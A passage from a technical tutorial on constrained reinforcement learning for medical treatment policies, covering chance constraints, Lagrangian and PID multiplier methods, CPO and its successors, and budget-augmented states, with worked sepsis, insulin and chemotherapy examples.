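The strictest of the five limits requires C ≤ d on every trajectory, apart from events of zero probability. This limit is realistic when the policy controls the cost directly, as with a cumulative drug dose. But low blood pressure also depends on how each patient responds, so no policy can guarantee that every patient will have fewer than 10 hours of it.

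Wachi and colleagues show that this budget is equivalent to a limit on each step that changes over time. Without discounting, the limit at each step is whatever remains of the budget:

> remaining budget at step t = d − (total cost before step t)

In the earlier doxorubicin example with a cap of 500 mg/m², only 20 mg/m² is left after eight cycles, so the policy can't give a ninth dose of 60 mg/m². Wachi and colleagues add that limits which must hold with certainty usually lead to safer policies with lower reward.

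### Limits on each step separately

Other limits apply to each step separately. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sets a maximum acceptable risk for each stage of treatment, with type 2 diabetes as the main example. Stagewise limits are easy to explain and prevent a policy from concentrating its risk in one stage.

The risk can still accumulate. Suppose the probability that an insulin policy causes severe hypoglycaemia is limited to 0.1% on any given day. If the risk is always at that limit and the days are independent, about 31% of patients will have at least one episode in a year.

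In the sepsis example, whether policy A meets an hourly limit depends on timing. If the unsafe hours under A are spread evenly over the 72 hours, 2.8% of patients are unsafe at any given hour, and A meets a limit of 5% per hour. If everyone's pressure drops at hours 10 and 11, A far exceeds the limit. Policy B meets it in both cases, since it never has more than five unsafe patients at once. The hourly limit does not measure whether they are the same five each time, as they are under B.

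Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that limits on the average cost at each step imply a budget for the whole trajectory. Here, limiting the chance of an unsafe hour to 5% in each of 72 hours allows at most 3.6 unsafe hours per patient on average. But a budget for the whole trajectory doesn't imply a limit at each step. A can stay within the budget and still exceed 5% in some hours if its unsafe hours coincide across patients.

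Zhao and colleagues' method limits each patient's highest cost at any step, averaged over patients. When every cost is 0 or 1, this average is the probability that a patient has at least one unsafe step. They describe limiting the maximum as equivalent to enforcing safety at each step, but limiting the average maximum is much stricter than limiting the average cost at each step. If A's unsafe hours are spread evenly, the average cost in each hour is 2.8%, while the average maximum is 100%.

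Limits on the risk at each step can guarantee a limit on the risk over the whole trajectory if they are tight enough. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), the designers choose an overall risk limit and divide it by twice the maximum number of treatment decisions. The factor of two allows for what may happen between decisions. With an overall limit of 5% and eight decisions, each decision may carry a risk of about 0.3%.

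### From an average count to a probability

Joint chance constraints are hard to optimise directly. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) calls them generally intractable and notes that earlier methods limit a simpler quantity instead. The usual substitute is the expected number of unsafe steps, which an ordinary CMDP algorithm can limit.

Let N be the number of unsafe steps in a trajectory, and let I be 1 if there is at least one and 0 if there are none. N can't be smaller than I, because both are 0 on a safe trajectory and N is at least 1 on any other. The same must be true of their averages, and the average of I is the probability of an unsafe trajectory:

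> P(N ≥ 1) = E[I] ≤ E[N]

This is a case of Markov's inequality, P(N ≥ k) ≤ E[N]/k, which holds for any positive k. If E[N] is limited to 0.05, an average of five unsafe steps per hundred patients, then at most 5% of patients can have an unsafe step. Wachi and colleagues reach the same result by adding up the probabilities of being unsafe at each step.

Discounting weakens the guarantee, because it makes late unsafe steps count for less than one. If the steps run from 0 to T, the last has a weight of γᵀ and all the others weigh at least as much. The discounted count is therefore at least γᵀ times the true count, which gives

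> P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ (discounted budget) / γᵀ

In the sepsis example with 18 four-hour steps, T is 17. At γ = 0.99, the last step has a weight of 0.843, and a discounted budget of 0.05 guarantees only 0.05/0.843, or about 5.9%. The gap widens with stronger discounting or more steps:

| Steps | γ | Guaranteed limit on P(any unsafe step), for a budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 18 | 0.99 | 5.9% |
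| 18 | 0.95 | 12.0% |
| 72 | 0.99 | 10.2% |

The last row covers the same three days in hourly steps. A designer who shortens the step without changing γ therefore weakens the guarantee, even if the budget stays the same. Mestres and colleagues still prefer γ below 1, because it worked better in their robot experiments, and suggest shrinking the budget to compensate. For 18 steps at γ = 0.99, a discounted budget of 0.042 is small enough to guarantee 5%.

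When treatment lasts for years, no fixed budget can guarantee much this way, because γᵀ approaches zero. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) therefore adjusts the constraint so that the guarantee holds up to a chosen time.

Yan and colleagues use a discounted budget to limit the probability that a patient's state and treatment ever become unlike those in the records. They argue that with γ close enough to 1, the budget guarantees the same probability without correction. But the argument relies on costs after the period of interest to offset the discounting. If a policy goes wrong only at the last step of the period and never afterwards, the uncorrected guarantee can fail at any γ below 1. Dividing by γᵀ avoids the problem.

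### Why the bound is cautious, and when it fails

The bound can be far above the true probability, because a patient with 40 unsafe hours adds 40 to the count but is only one patient. For policy B, the bound is 2, or 200%, while the true probability is 5%. To guarantee a probability of at most 5% using the expected count, B would have to cut its unsafe hours from 200 to 5 per hundred patients, even though only 5% of patients have any now.

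The bound is much closer to the true risk when unsafe steps are rare and scattered. For the insulin policy with a daily risk of 0.1%, it gives 36.5% a year, while the true risk is about 31%. But low blood pressure often lasts several hours, and the longer each episode lasts, the more the bound overstates the risk.

One way to remove the exaggeration is to count only the first unsafe step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), the unsafe event can occur at most once in a trajectory, so its expected count equals its probability. This works naturally for death, but for low blood pressure the state would have to record whether the patient had already had an unsafe hour, and later unsafe hours would again not be counted.

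This caution does not protect against a wrong model. The inequality holds for the true expected count, but the algorithm has only an estimate of it. Suppose a model fitted to hospital records predicts that each of 18 steps has a 0.2% risk of being unsafe. The predicted count is 0.036, which is within a budget of 0.05. If the real risk is 1% per step, the expected count is 0.18, and if the steps are independent, about 17% of patients will have at least one unsafe step.

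Yan and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their proof, calling the step from the fitted model to the real patient heuristic. They hope to keep the error small by using a short horizon and staying close to the recorded data. A tighter budget also helps if the designers can say how wrong the model might be, but they can't work that out from the inequality.

### Choosing the budget and the probability

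Clinical guidelines are most useful for defining an unsafe step. Yan and colleagues, for example, take their minimum values for oxygen saturation (92%) and urine output (0.5 mL per kg of body weight per hour) from guidelines. These thresholds don't determine how many hours below them are acceptable, or for how many patients.

A practical starting point is to base the budget on usual care. A hospital can count the unsafe hours in its own records, both on average and among the worst 5% of patients, and require a new policy to do no worse. Setting the budget this way needs no model of the patient, because the counts describe treatment that doctors gave. It also allows for patients who arrive with low blood pressure. However, the budget reflects the faults of current practice, and sparse measurements will miss some unsafe hours.

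Another way to set the budget is to start from the harm doctors would accept. If each hour of low blood pressure added 0.2 percentage points to the risk of kidney failure, and doctors would accept one extra percentage point, the budget would be 5 hours. But this requires an estimate of the harm caused by low pressure itself, separate from the illness behind it, and the glucose trials showed how hard that is to obtain.

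The probability level is easier to judge as a number of patients. In a unit that treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year, a 5% limit allows 50 unsafe trajectories and a 1% limit allows 10. The level should also be possible to check. If none of 300 patients has the event, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Checking a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 patients with no events. An average over the worst 5% of trajectories is similarly hard to check, because in a study of 100 patients it uses only five patients.

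Designers can also train a policy for each of several budgets and show doctors the estimated survival for each. In the earlier example with three policies, going from 3 to 6 unsafe steps per patient saved two more lives in a hundred. A doctor choosing between those policies still has to decide how many more unsafe steps are acceptable to save another life, but can see how survival is likely to change.

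Better data would improve all these estimates but wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) calls the probability level a "user-specified risk tolerance parameter", and in medicine it isn't obvious whether that user is the hospital, the doctor or the patient. Given a choice between 2 unsafe hours for certain and a 5% chance of 40, some patients would accept the 5% chance and others would refuse it.

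It also matters whether anyone could have predicted who the five patients under policy B would be. If chance alone determines who they are, all 100 patients face the same risk. If all five have kidney disease, the policy protects everyone else at their expense. Every limit in the table gives the same result in both cases. The designers can set a separate limit for patients with kidney disease, but they first have to decide which groups are entitled to one.

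## Algorithms that keep the average total cost within a budget

Linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear limits, can find the best policy for a CMDP with a modest number of states and known transition probabilities. The sepsis simulator, with 716 states and 25 treatments, is small enough for this method. Models with continuous measurements such as glucose have too many states, so designers use a neural network as the policy and improve it in many small updates.

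Most of the algorithms below need new trajectories after each update to measure the changed policy's cost, so in medicine they run on a simulator or a model fitted to patient records.

### A price that adjusts itself

A Lagrangian method charges a price for cost, as a fixed penalty does, but changes the price during training. The price λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. For a given λ, the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

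> L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × ( J_C(π) − d )

J_R(π) and J_C(π) are the average total reward and cost under π, and d is the budget. With λ fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step earns r − λc. The algorithm then corrects the price, using a step size K:

> new λ = max( 0, λ + K × ( J_C(π) − d ) )

Of the three sepsis policies described earlier, A saves 80% of patients with 1 unsafe step on average, B saves 84% with 3, and C saves 86% with 6. The limit is 3 unsafe steps on average, and K is 0.002. At λ = 0, the algorithm selects C, which is 3 steps over the limit, so λ rises to 0.006. C still scores highest, so λ rises again to 0.012. B then scores highest, and λ stops changing because B exactly meets the limit. In the hospital where C saves 88%, the algorithm would still select C at λ = 0.012, but it would select B after the next rise, to 0.018.

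A real algorithm has no list of finished policies to choose from. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, build theirs on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method for training neural network policies. The combination, PPO-Lagrangian, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy on a batch of simulated patients and record the rewards and costs.
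2. Compare the average total cost with the budget and update λ.
3. Estimate the *advantage* of each treatment given, which is how much more reward it leads to than the policy's average in that state. Do the same for cost.
4. Make treatments more likely if their reward advantage minus λ times their cost advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

PPO limits how much the fourth step can change the policy. If the limit is 20% and the old policy gave a dose with probability 10%, raising that probability above 12% in one update does not increase the objective further. Stooke and colleagues also divide the combined advantage by 1 + λ, because a large multiplier λ would otherwise cause huge changes to the policy.

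The right value of λ depends on the units of the reward. If designers score survival as 100 instead of 1, λ has to end up 100 times larger, which takes much longer with the same K. Stooke and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the cost part of the update to match the reward part.

### Why the cost oscillates

The multiplier rule adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising as long as the cost is over budget. λ is therefore highest just as the cost returns to the budget, when the policy needs no further correction. The high λ then pushes the cost too far below the budget, λ shrinks, and the cost climbs again.

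In a simple invented model, pursuing reward raises the average cost by 2 unsafe hours per update, and each unit of λ lowers it by 1, so the cost is steady only when λ = 2. The budget is 10 hours, and training starts at that cost with λ = 0 and K = 0.25. The last two columns show results with a second term added to the rule, explained below.

| Update | Cost, standard rule | λ, standard rule | Cost, extra term | λ, extra term |
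|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 14.1 | 2.4 | 11.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 2.0 |

Under the standard rule, the cost peaks at update 3 and the multiplier at update 6, a quarter of a cycle later. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag with simulated robots. This lag is typical of integral control, in which a controller responds only to the accumulated error.

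In a simulator the swings harm no one, but they make the final policy depend on when training stops. Stopping at update 3 gives a policy that causes 14 unsafe hours per patient, while stopping at update 9 gives one that causes 6 but probably earns less reward than the budget would have allowed.

The remedy of Stooke and colleagues is PID control (proportional, integral, derivative), which many industrial controllers use:

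> λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_D × (latest rise in cost)

Neither the sum nor λ can fall below zero. The proportional term, which is the extra term in the table with K_P = 1, responds immediately to a violation and disappears when the violation ends. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is rising, even if it is still under budget, and has no effect when the cost is falling. The integral term is needed because without it λ would drop to zero whenever the cost held steady at the budget, and the policy would increase the cost again in pursuit of reward.

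A larger K in the standard rule also reduces the swings, but when Stooke and colleagues tried this, λ jumped between extremes and the reward fell.

Rare, severe harm makes the multiplier harder to control. Under the policy described earlier, 5% of patients have 40 unsafe hours each and the rest have none. The true average is 2 hours, but a batch of 100 simulated patients will usually contain 1 to 10 of those who are harmed, so the measured average ranges from 0.4 to 4 hours. With a budget of 2 hours, λ then rises and falls by chance. The derivative term is especially sensitive to this noise, and Stooke and colleagues smooth both the derivative and proportional terms.

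### When a price can replace the budget

For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. D(λ) is at least the best reward attainable within the budget, because L is at least as large as the reward for any policy that meets the budget. The smallest D(λ) is the tightest of these upper bounds, and the *duality gap* is the difference between it and that best reward. If the gap is positive, no value of λ can exactly replace the budget constraint.

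Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded, at least one policy stays strictly under the budget (Slater's condition), and the policy can be any rule that assigns probabilities to treatments in each state. The theorem covers discounted totals over an unlimited number of steps.

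Slater's condition fails for a budget of zero, since no policy can have a negative cost. It holds only narrowly when the budget is close to the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, as it may be for low blood pressure in sepsis. The price can then become very large. Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, show that, for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the right multiplier is at most

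> 1 / ( margin × (1 − γ) )

where the margin is how far below the budget the safest policy can get. At γ = 0.99, a margin of 1 unsafe step gives a maximum of 100, and a margin of 0.1 gives 1,000.

A neural network can't represent every policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap stays small if the network can closely approximate any policy. Their theorem applies to the best policy for each weight on the cost penalty, which training may not find.

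The convergence guarantees also do not apply to the last policy in training. Jain and colleagues' guarantees cover the average reward and cost of all the policies produced during training. The average budget violation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of updates, so halving it takes four times as many updates. They also found that an earlier Lagrangian method was very sensitive to its step sizes, and proposed a version with no step sizes to tune.

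### Half the patients on the costlier policy

The zero duality gap depends on allowing randomized policies. Suppose only two policies are available. The first earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, the second earns 6 at a cost of 0, and the budget is 2. Then L is 10 − 2λ for the first policy and 6 + 2λ for the second. The first policy has the higher L when λ is below 1, and the second does when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, L is 8 for both.

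The first policy exceeds the budget, and the second has an average reward of only 6. But if a fair coin decides which policy each patient gets, the average reward is (10 + 6)/2 = 8 and the average cost is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. This is the best possible mixture, and it closes the gap. Paternain and colleagues' proof relies on the same idea. For any mixture of two policies, there is a single policy that randomises at individual decisions and has the same average reward and cost.

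A Lagrangian method may still not find the mixture, because at λ = 1 both policies and every mixture of them have the same score. An optimiser could return any of these, including the policy with a cost of 4. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much time as possible in a third place. Tossing a coin at each move solves the problem, but no fixed multipliers reliably lead to that solution.

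Their remedy is to train a policy that takes λ as an input and to keep updating λ while the policy is in use. In the two-policy example, λ would hover around 1 and the policies would alternate, so the long-run average would meet the budget. But in a hospital, one patient's dose would depend on how many unsafe hours earlier patients had. Updating λ separately for each patient avoids this, but each patient's 18 decisions are too few for a guarantee about long-run averages.

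The coin toss means that two patients with identical records get different treatment for no clinical reason. Clinical trials also randomize patients, but there usually nobody knows which treatment is better. Here the designers believe they know the reward and cost of each policy, and they toss the coin only to use up the budget. They could instead give everyone the safer policy and lose 2 units of reward per patient, or look for a sign of which patients benefit most from the costlier one. If the costlier policy adds 6 units for half the patients and 2 for the other half, giving it only to the first half gives an average reward of 9 at the same cost.

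The problem is much smaller than the example suggests when there are many patient states. In a CMDP with finitely many states and treatments, a single budget never requires randomisation in more than one state. However, neural network policies usually assign probabilities to doses in every state. If the hospital always gives the most probable dose, the average cost can differ from the one measured in training. In the example, a policy that chooses the costlier option 51% of the time has an average cost of 2.04, but always choosing it raises the cost to 4.

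### Solving a small constrained problem at each update

Instead of waiting for a price to settle, the algorithm of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), tries to meet the budget at every update. To do so it must predict the cost of a policy that it hasn't yet run:

> predicted cost = J_C(π) + (average cost advantage of the new policy's choices) / (1 − γ)

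The average is over the states that the current policy π visits. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, so the prediction is reliable only for small changes to the policy. CPO therefore searches within a *trust region*, the set of policies whose treatment probabilities differ from those of π by at most δ on average. It measures this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.

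Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. CPO replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations and chooses the change x in the network's parameters that solves

> maximise g·x subject to J_C(π) − d + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ x·Hx ≤ δ

Here g and b are the slopes of reward and predicted cost, and the matrix H converts a change in parameters into a change in treatment probabilities.

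An insulin policy might have a single parameter that controls how readily it gives insulin. Raising the parameter by 1 adds 2 units of reward and 5 hours of low glucose. The trust region allows changes of up to 0.3 in either direction, and the budget is 10 hours. If the current cost is 9 hours, the best change is +0.2, which brings the predicted cost to 10. A Lagrangian method with λ still near zero would have raised the parameter more and exceeded the budget.

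If the current cost is 12 hours, returning to the budget requires a change of −0.4, which the trust region doesn't allow. CPO therefore takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and reduces cost as much as the trust region allows. The parameter falls by 0.3, and the predicted cost falls to 10.5 hours. At the next update, a change of −0.1 is enough to return to the budget, so CPO can optimize reward again.

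After either kind of step, CPO checks the proposed change against the recorded trajectories and shrinks it if the estimates don't satisfy the limits. It also recalculates its multipliers from scratch at each update, so they don't carry the accumulated violations that make PPO-Lagrangian oscillate. CPO requires more computation than simpler Lagrangian methods, which did as well or better in a robot comparison cited by Stooke and colleagues.

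### What the CPO bound guarantees

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one update can exceed the budget, provided that it solves the trust-region problem exactly:

> J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions in that state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the cost can exceed the budget by up to (0.99 × √0.02 / 0.0001) × ε, or about 1,400 × ε.

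If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 at γ = 0.99, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07. For a sepsis stay of 18 steps, the discounted total is at most 16.5, and ε must be below about 0.012. Few designers could promise this, because it means the new choices can't add more than about a hundredth of an unsafe step to the expected total in any patient state.

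The multiple is this large because the bound divides by (1 − γ)². It is about 13 at γ = 0.9, 54 at 0.95, and over 141,000 at 0.999. The budget is meaningful only if late unsafe steps count fully, which requires a discount factor close to 1, where the bound is too loose to be useful. Reducing the multiple from 1,400 to 1 would require a δ about two million times smaller, and training would then make almost no progress.

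*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to a constraint that also accounts for the spread of costs, but it has the same difficulty when γ approaches 1. It also notes that such bounds leave out the error in estimating advantages and costs from a limited number of trajectories. That error may be the larger problem for a medical policy.

The bound describes the worst case, and typical updates do much better. In robot tests by Achiam and colleagues, CPO kept the cost near its limit. But in most of these tests, they added a safety margin rather than relying on the bound. They increased the cost by the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In glucose control, this would penalize states where glucose is falling but not yet low.

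*Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that methods with such guarantees still commit violations in practice. Its method trains a second, deliberately unsafe policy and steers each update away from that policy's choices. Since CPO constrains only the average cost, individual trajectories can have much higher costs. In *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car trained with CPO had an average cost of 16.75, but about one trajectory in ten had a cost of 53 or more.

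### Projections, penalties and barriers

Several later methods keep parts of CPO but change how they bring the policy back within budget. Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, ignoring the budget, and then projects the result onto the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within budget. In the insulin example with a current cost of 9 hours, the first step is +0.3 and the projection reduces it to +0.2.

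With a current cost of 12, the first step raises the predicted cost to 13.5. The projection then lowers the parameter by 0.7, which brings the predicted cost down to 10. PCPO needs no separate recovery step, but the parameter's net change of −0.4 lies outside the trust region, where the prediction is less reliable.

FOCOPS (first-order constrained optimization in policy space) first computes the ideal treatment probabilities within the budget, whether or not the network can produce them, and then trains the network to match them. CUP (constrained update projection) improves the policy and then projects it back within the budget, as PCPO does. FOCOPS and CUP use only slopes and avoid the matrix H, which would have 100 million entries for a network with 10,000 parameters. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) argue in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement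 Learning* that projection methods often can't guarantee the best policy.

Another group of methods adds a term to the objective and needs neither a projection nor a changing multiplier. P3O (penalized PPO) subtracts κ × max(0, J_C − d), which penalizes only the part of the average cost J_C that exceeds the budget d. IPO (interior-point policy optimization) adds log(d − J_C)/t, which falls without limit as J_C approaches d. A larger t makes this drop sharper and lets the policy get closer to the budget.

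The two-policy example shows the difference. The table assumes perfect optimisation over every mixture of the two policies.

| Method and setting | Share on the costlier policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price on all cost, 0.9 | 100% | 10 | 4 |
| Fixed price on all cost, 1.1 | 0% | 6 | 0 |
| P3O, κ = 0.9 | 100% | 10 | 4 |
| P3O, κ = 1.1 | 50% | 8 | 2 |
| P3O, κ = 10 | 50% | 8 | 2 |
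| IPO, t = 1 | 25% | 7 | 1 |
| IPO, t = 10 | 47.5% | 7.9 | 1.9 |

With P3O, designers only need to set the penalty weight κ high enough, not exactly, and the method finds the mixture without a tie between policies. But a high κ also multiplies any error in the estimated cost. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024) criticise P3O for this in *e-COP*.

IPO keeps the average total cost slightly below the budget, which gives up some reward but leaves a margin. A larger weakness is that its logarithmic penalty is undefined once the cost exceeds the budget, so the policy must start within the budget and stay there throughout training. Agnihotri and colleagues say this isn't achievable in practice. An untrained insulin policy would rarely start within the budget, although one that copies usual care might.

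### Hospital stays with a fixed length

CPO and most of its successors assume discounted costs over an infinite horizon and look for a single policy that applies at every step. But a 72-hour record of sepsis treatment ends after 18 steps. Agnihotri and colleagues designed e-COP for such finite episodes.

The constraint applies to the undiscounted total cost, so an unsafe hour on the third day counts as much as one on the first. The policy can also vary by step. This can matter even when the patient's state is the same, because a fluid dose at step 2 affects sixteen later steps and the same dose at step 17 affects only one. The algorithm updates the policy for the last step first and works backwards.

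e-COP also changes the penalty. In P3O, the penalty starts abruptly when the cost exceeds the budget, and training tends to become unstable around that point. e-COP adds a quadratic *damping* term, so the penalty starts when the predicted cost is still λ/β below the budget, where β sets the strength of the damping. With λ = 1 and β = 2, it starts half an unsafe hour below the budget. Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the damping leaves the best policies unchanged if λ and β are large enough, and their algorithm raises β during training when violations persist. The method also avoids the matrix H.

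Stooke and colleagues had already limited the undiscounted cost of finite episodes, and designers could already make any policy depend on time by including the step number in the state. The main addition is an update and a theory designed for finite episodes from the start.

A fixed end time fits a 72-hour record better than a real hospital stay, which ends in discharge or death at an unpredictable time. If an insulin policy's inputs reveal which step is the last, the policy can also give a large final dose whose effect on glucose comes too late to be counted. Designers can guard against this by counting costs for several hours after the last decision.

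### Newer methods for staying near the limit

The older algorithms are still used as baselines and components. Hazra and colleagues test their method against eight of them, including PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, IPO and P3O, and other recent methods add a correction to a Lagrangian algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian oscillates because, near the limit, its penalty increases too late, overcorrects, and then decreases too soon. Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 addresses this behaviour.

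Hazra and colleagues attribute the instability to penalties that begin only after a violation. They include IPO in this criticism, although its barrier acts before the limit is reached. Their method, IP3O, replaces P3O's penalty with a smooth curve that still rises in proportion to any excess over the budget, but becomes a small bonus below the budget and levels off as the cost falls further. With the simplest setting, the incentive to reduce cost is 37% as strong at 1 unit below the budget as it is at the budget, and 5% as strong at 3 units below.

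The early pressure can lower the reward. In the two-policy example, with a penalty weight of 2, the best mixture has a cost of 1.3 and a reward of 7.3, short of the attainable 8, because the bonus for staying below the budget outweighs the lost reward. This contradicts the statement by Hazra and colleagues that the best policy is unchanged if the weight is at least as large as the right multiplier, which is 1 in this example. The lower reward may be acceptable in medicine, where a margin below the budget is welcome, but the designers would be choosing that margin indirectly, through the weight.

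Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, concentrate on the delay in the multiplier. They keep the standard rule for λ and add a correction that applies only while the cost is over budget:

> effective multiplier = λ + α × (excess cost) / (slope of the cost)²

The constant α is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove in one step. With an excess of 2 hours and an α of 0.5, the correction aims to remove 1 hour. If a unit change in the policy's parameter changes the cost by 4 hours, the correction adds only 0.06 to the multiplier, because a small change in the parameter is enough to remove that hour. If a unit change moves the cost by only half an hour, the correction adds 4. The correction resembles the proportional term in PID control, but its strength adjusts to how much the cost changes with the parameter. The correction is zero when the cost is within the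 budget, so the method keeps the same solutions as the original problem.

For rare events such as severe hypoglycaemia, the estimated slope can be close to zero only because few simulated patients had one. Dividing by the square of that slope would produce a very large correction. Belouadah and colleagues cap and smooth the weight, which helps, but simulating more patients would be better.

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, work with *off-policy* algorithms, which reuse trajectories from earlier versions of the policy and so need fewer new ones. They describe the same cycle, in which λ falls once the policy is safe, and optimizing for reward then pushes the policy back over the limit. They add that a policy that spends little time within the limit collects little data there, so its reward estimates are also poor.

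One method acts during training when a learned model predicts that a treatment will lead to too much cost. It samples small random changes to the dose, picks the one that best balances lower predicted cost with closeness to the original dose, and trains the policy towards it. If the model predicts too much cost from a vasopressor dose of 0.30, the target might be 0.26. The method doesn't correct doses when the policy runs, so a bad choice can still reach the patient.

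SGPC compares the budget with the cost predicted from each state, which is stricter than limiting the average. In the two-policy example, the best mixture gives half the patients a policy with a cost of 4, above the budget of 2. SGPC would steer away from that policy whenever a nearby dose had a lower predicted cost. Liu and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same only if it already satisfies their added constraint. The target also depends on the predicted cost, and if the model underestimates the risk of a dose, the method does not correct the error.

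## Algorithms that limit the cost of individual trajectories

To enforce a limit on each trajectory, a policy needs a state that includes the remaining budget, which is how much of the limit is left. Suppose two patients on insulin may each spend at most ten hours below 70 mg/dL. They have the same glucose reading and the same amount of insulin still active, but over the past week one has spent nine hours below 70 mg/dL and the other has spent none. A dose that is acceptable for the patient with ten hours left may be too risky for the patient with one. A policy whose state contains only current measurements has to treat them the same way, which can be good enough if the limit applies only to the average.

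### Putting the remaining budget into the state

*State augmentation* means adding such a quantity to the state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget b and update it after every step:

> b₀ = d
>
> bₜ₊₁ = ( bₜ − cₜ ) / γ

The policy earns the usual reward until b falls below zero, after which it receives a penalty of n at every step instead. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so designers can use any standard algorithm without a Lagrange multiplier.

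Suppose an insulin policy makes three decisions with a budget of one hour of low glucose, and γ = 1. A higher dose earns a reward of 3 but has a 50% chance of causing a low hour. A lower dose earns 1 and never causes one. The best policy gives the higher dose until a low hour occurs and the lower dose after that. One possible run looks like this:

| Decision | Budget left | Dose | Low hour | Reward |
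|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | higher | no | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | higher | yes | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | lower | no | 1 |

This policy earns 6.5 on average and never exceeds the budget. If the state included the decision number but not the budget, the policy could safely give the higher dose only once, for a total of 5. Giving it every time would earn 9 but put half the patients over budget.

Sootla and colleagues also tried the penalty without the extra state variable. On a simulated double pendulum, the resulting policy left much of the budget unused and performed its task worse.

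Discounting is also a problem here, because dividing by γ at each step makes an unused budget grow. In the 18-step sepsis example, a budget of 3 unsafe steps with γ = 0.9 grows to 8.6 after ten safe steps. Blood pressure can then stay low for all eight remaining steps, or 32 hours, without a violation. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 for the cost in all their experiments, and a medical designer should do the same.

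A single policy can also handle many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100. At budgets of 40 and 80, it kept to the limit more reliably than policies trained only with a budget of 60. This would suit doxorubicin, where a patient who has already received 200 mg/m² elsewhere starts with 300 mg/m² left under a cap of 500.

### The guarantee needs an infinite penalty

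Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within budget almost surely (with probability one). The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded before the penalty applies, that the range of doses is closed and bounded, and that the probabilities of outcomes vary smoothly with the state and dose. It also assumes that some policy can guarantee staying within the budget, which is possible when the budget limits cumulative drug dose but not when it limits low blood pressure in sepsis.

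Software has to use a finite penalty, so the algorithm may still exceed the limit if the reward is large enough. In the insulin example, suppose the patient has already had all the low hours the limit allows, and the higher dose has only a 1% chance of causing another. The algorithm still gains by choosing that dose unless the penalty is above 197. Very large penalties can cause problems too. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of extreme trajectories, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

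The penalty has two further drawbacks in medicine. The formula applies it from the step after a violation, so a violation at the last step of a hospital stay would go unpenalised. Designers can fix this by applying the penalty as soon as b turns negative. The more serious drawback is that once a patient is over budget, every treatment receives the same penalty, so the policy has no reason to choose a good one. As with the Magni reward, the policy could even favour death, because death ends the penalties. A medical version would have to keep the clinical reward and add the penalty to it.

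### Training on the worst trajectories

When no policy can keep every patient within budget, a limit on CVaR, the average cost of the worst trajectories, is a more realistic aim. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed algorithms for it. They rewrite the constraint with the trial threshold z from the earlier CVaR formula:

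> z + E[ max(C − z, 0) ] / α ≤ d

Their simplest algorithm runs the current policy on a batch of simulated patients and then makes three updates:

1. Raise z if more than a share α of the patients have a total cost of at least z, and lower it if fewer do.
2. Change the policy to increase reward and reduce cost above z, with λ as the price.
3. Raise λ if the left side of the constraint is over budget, and lower it if not.

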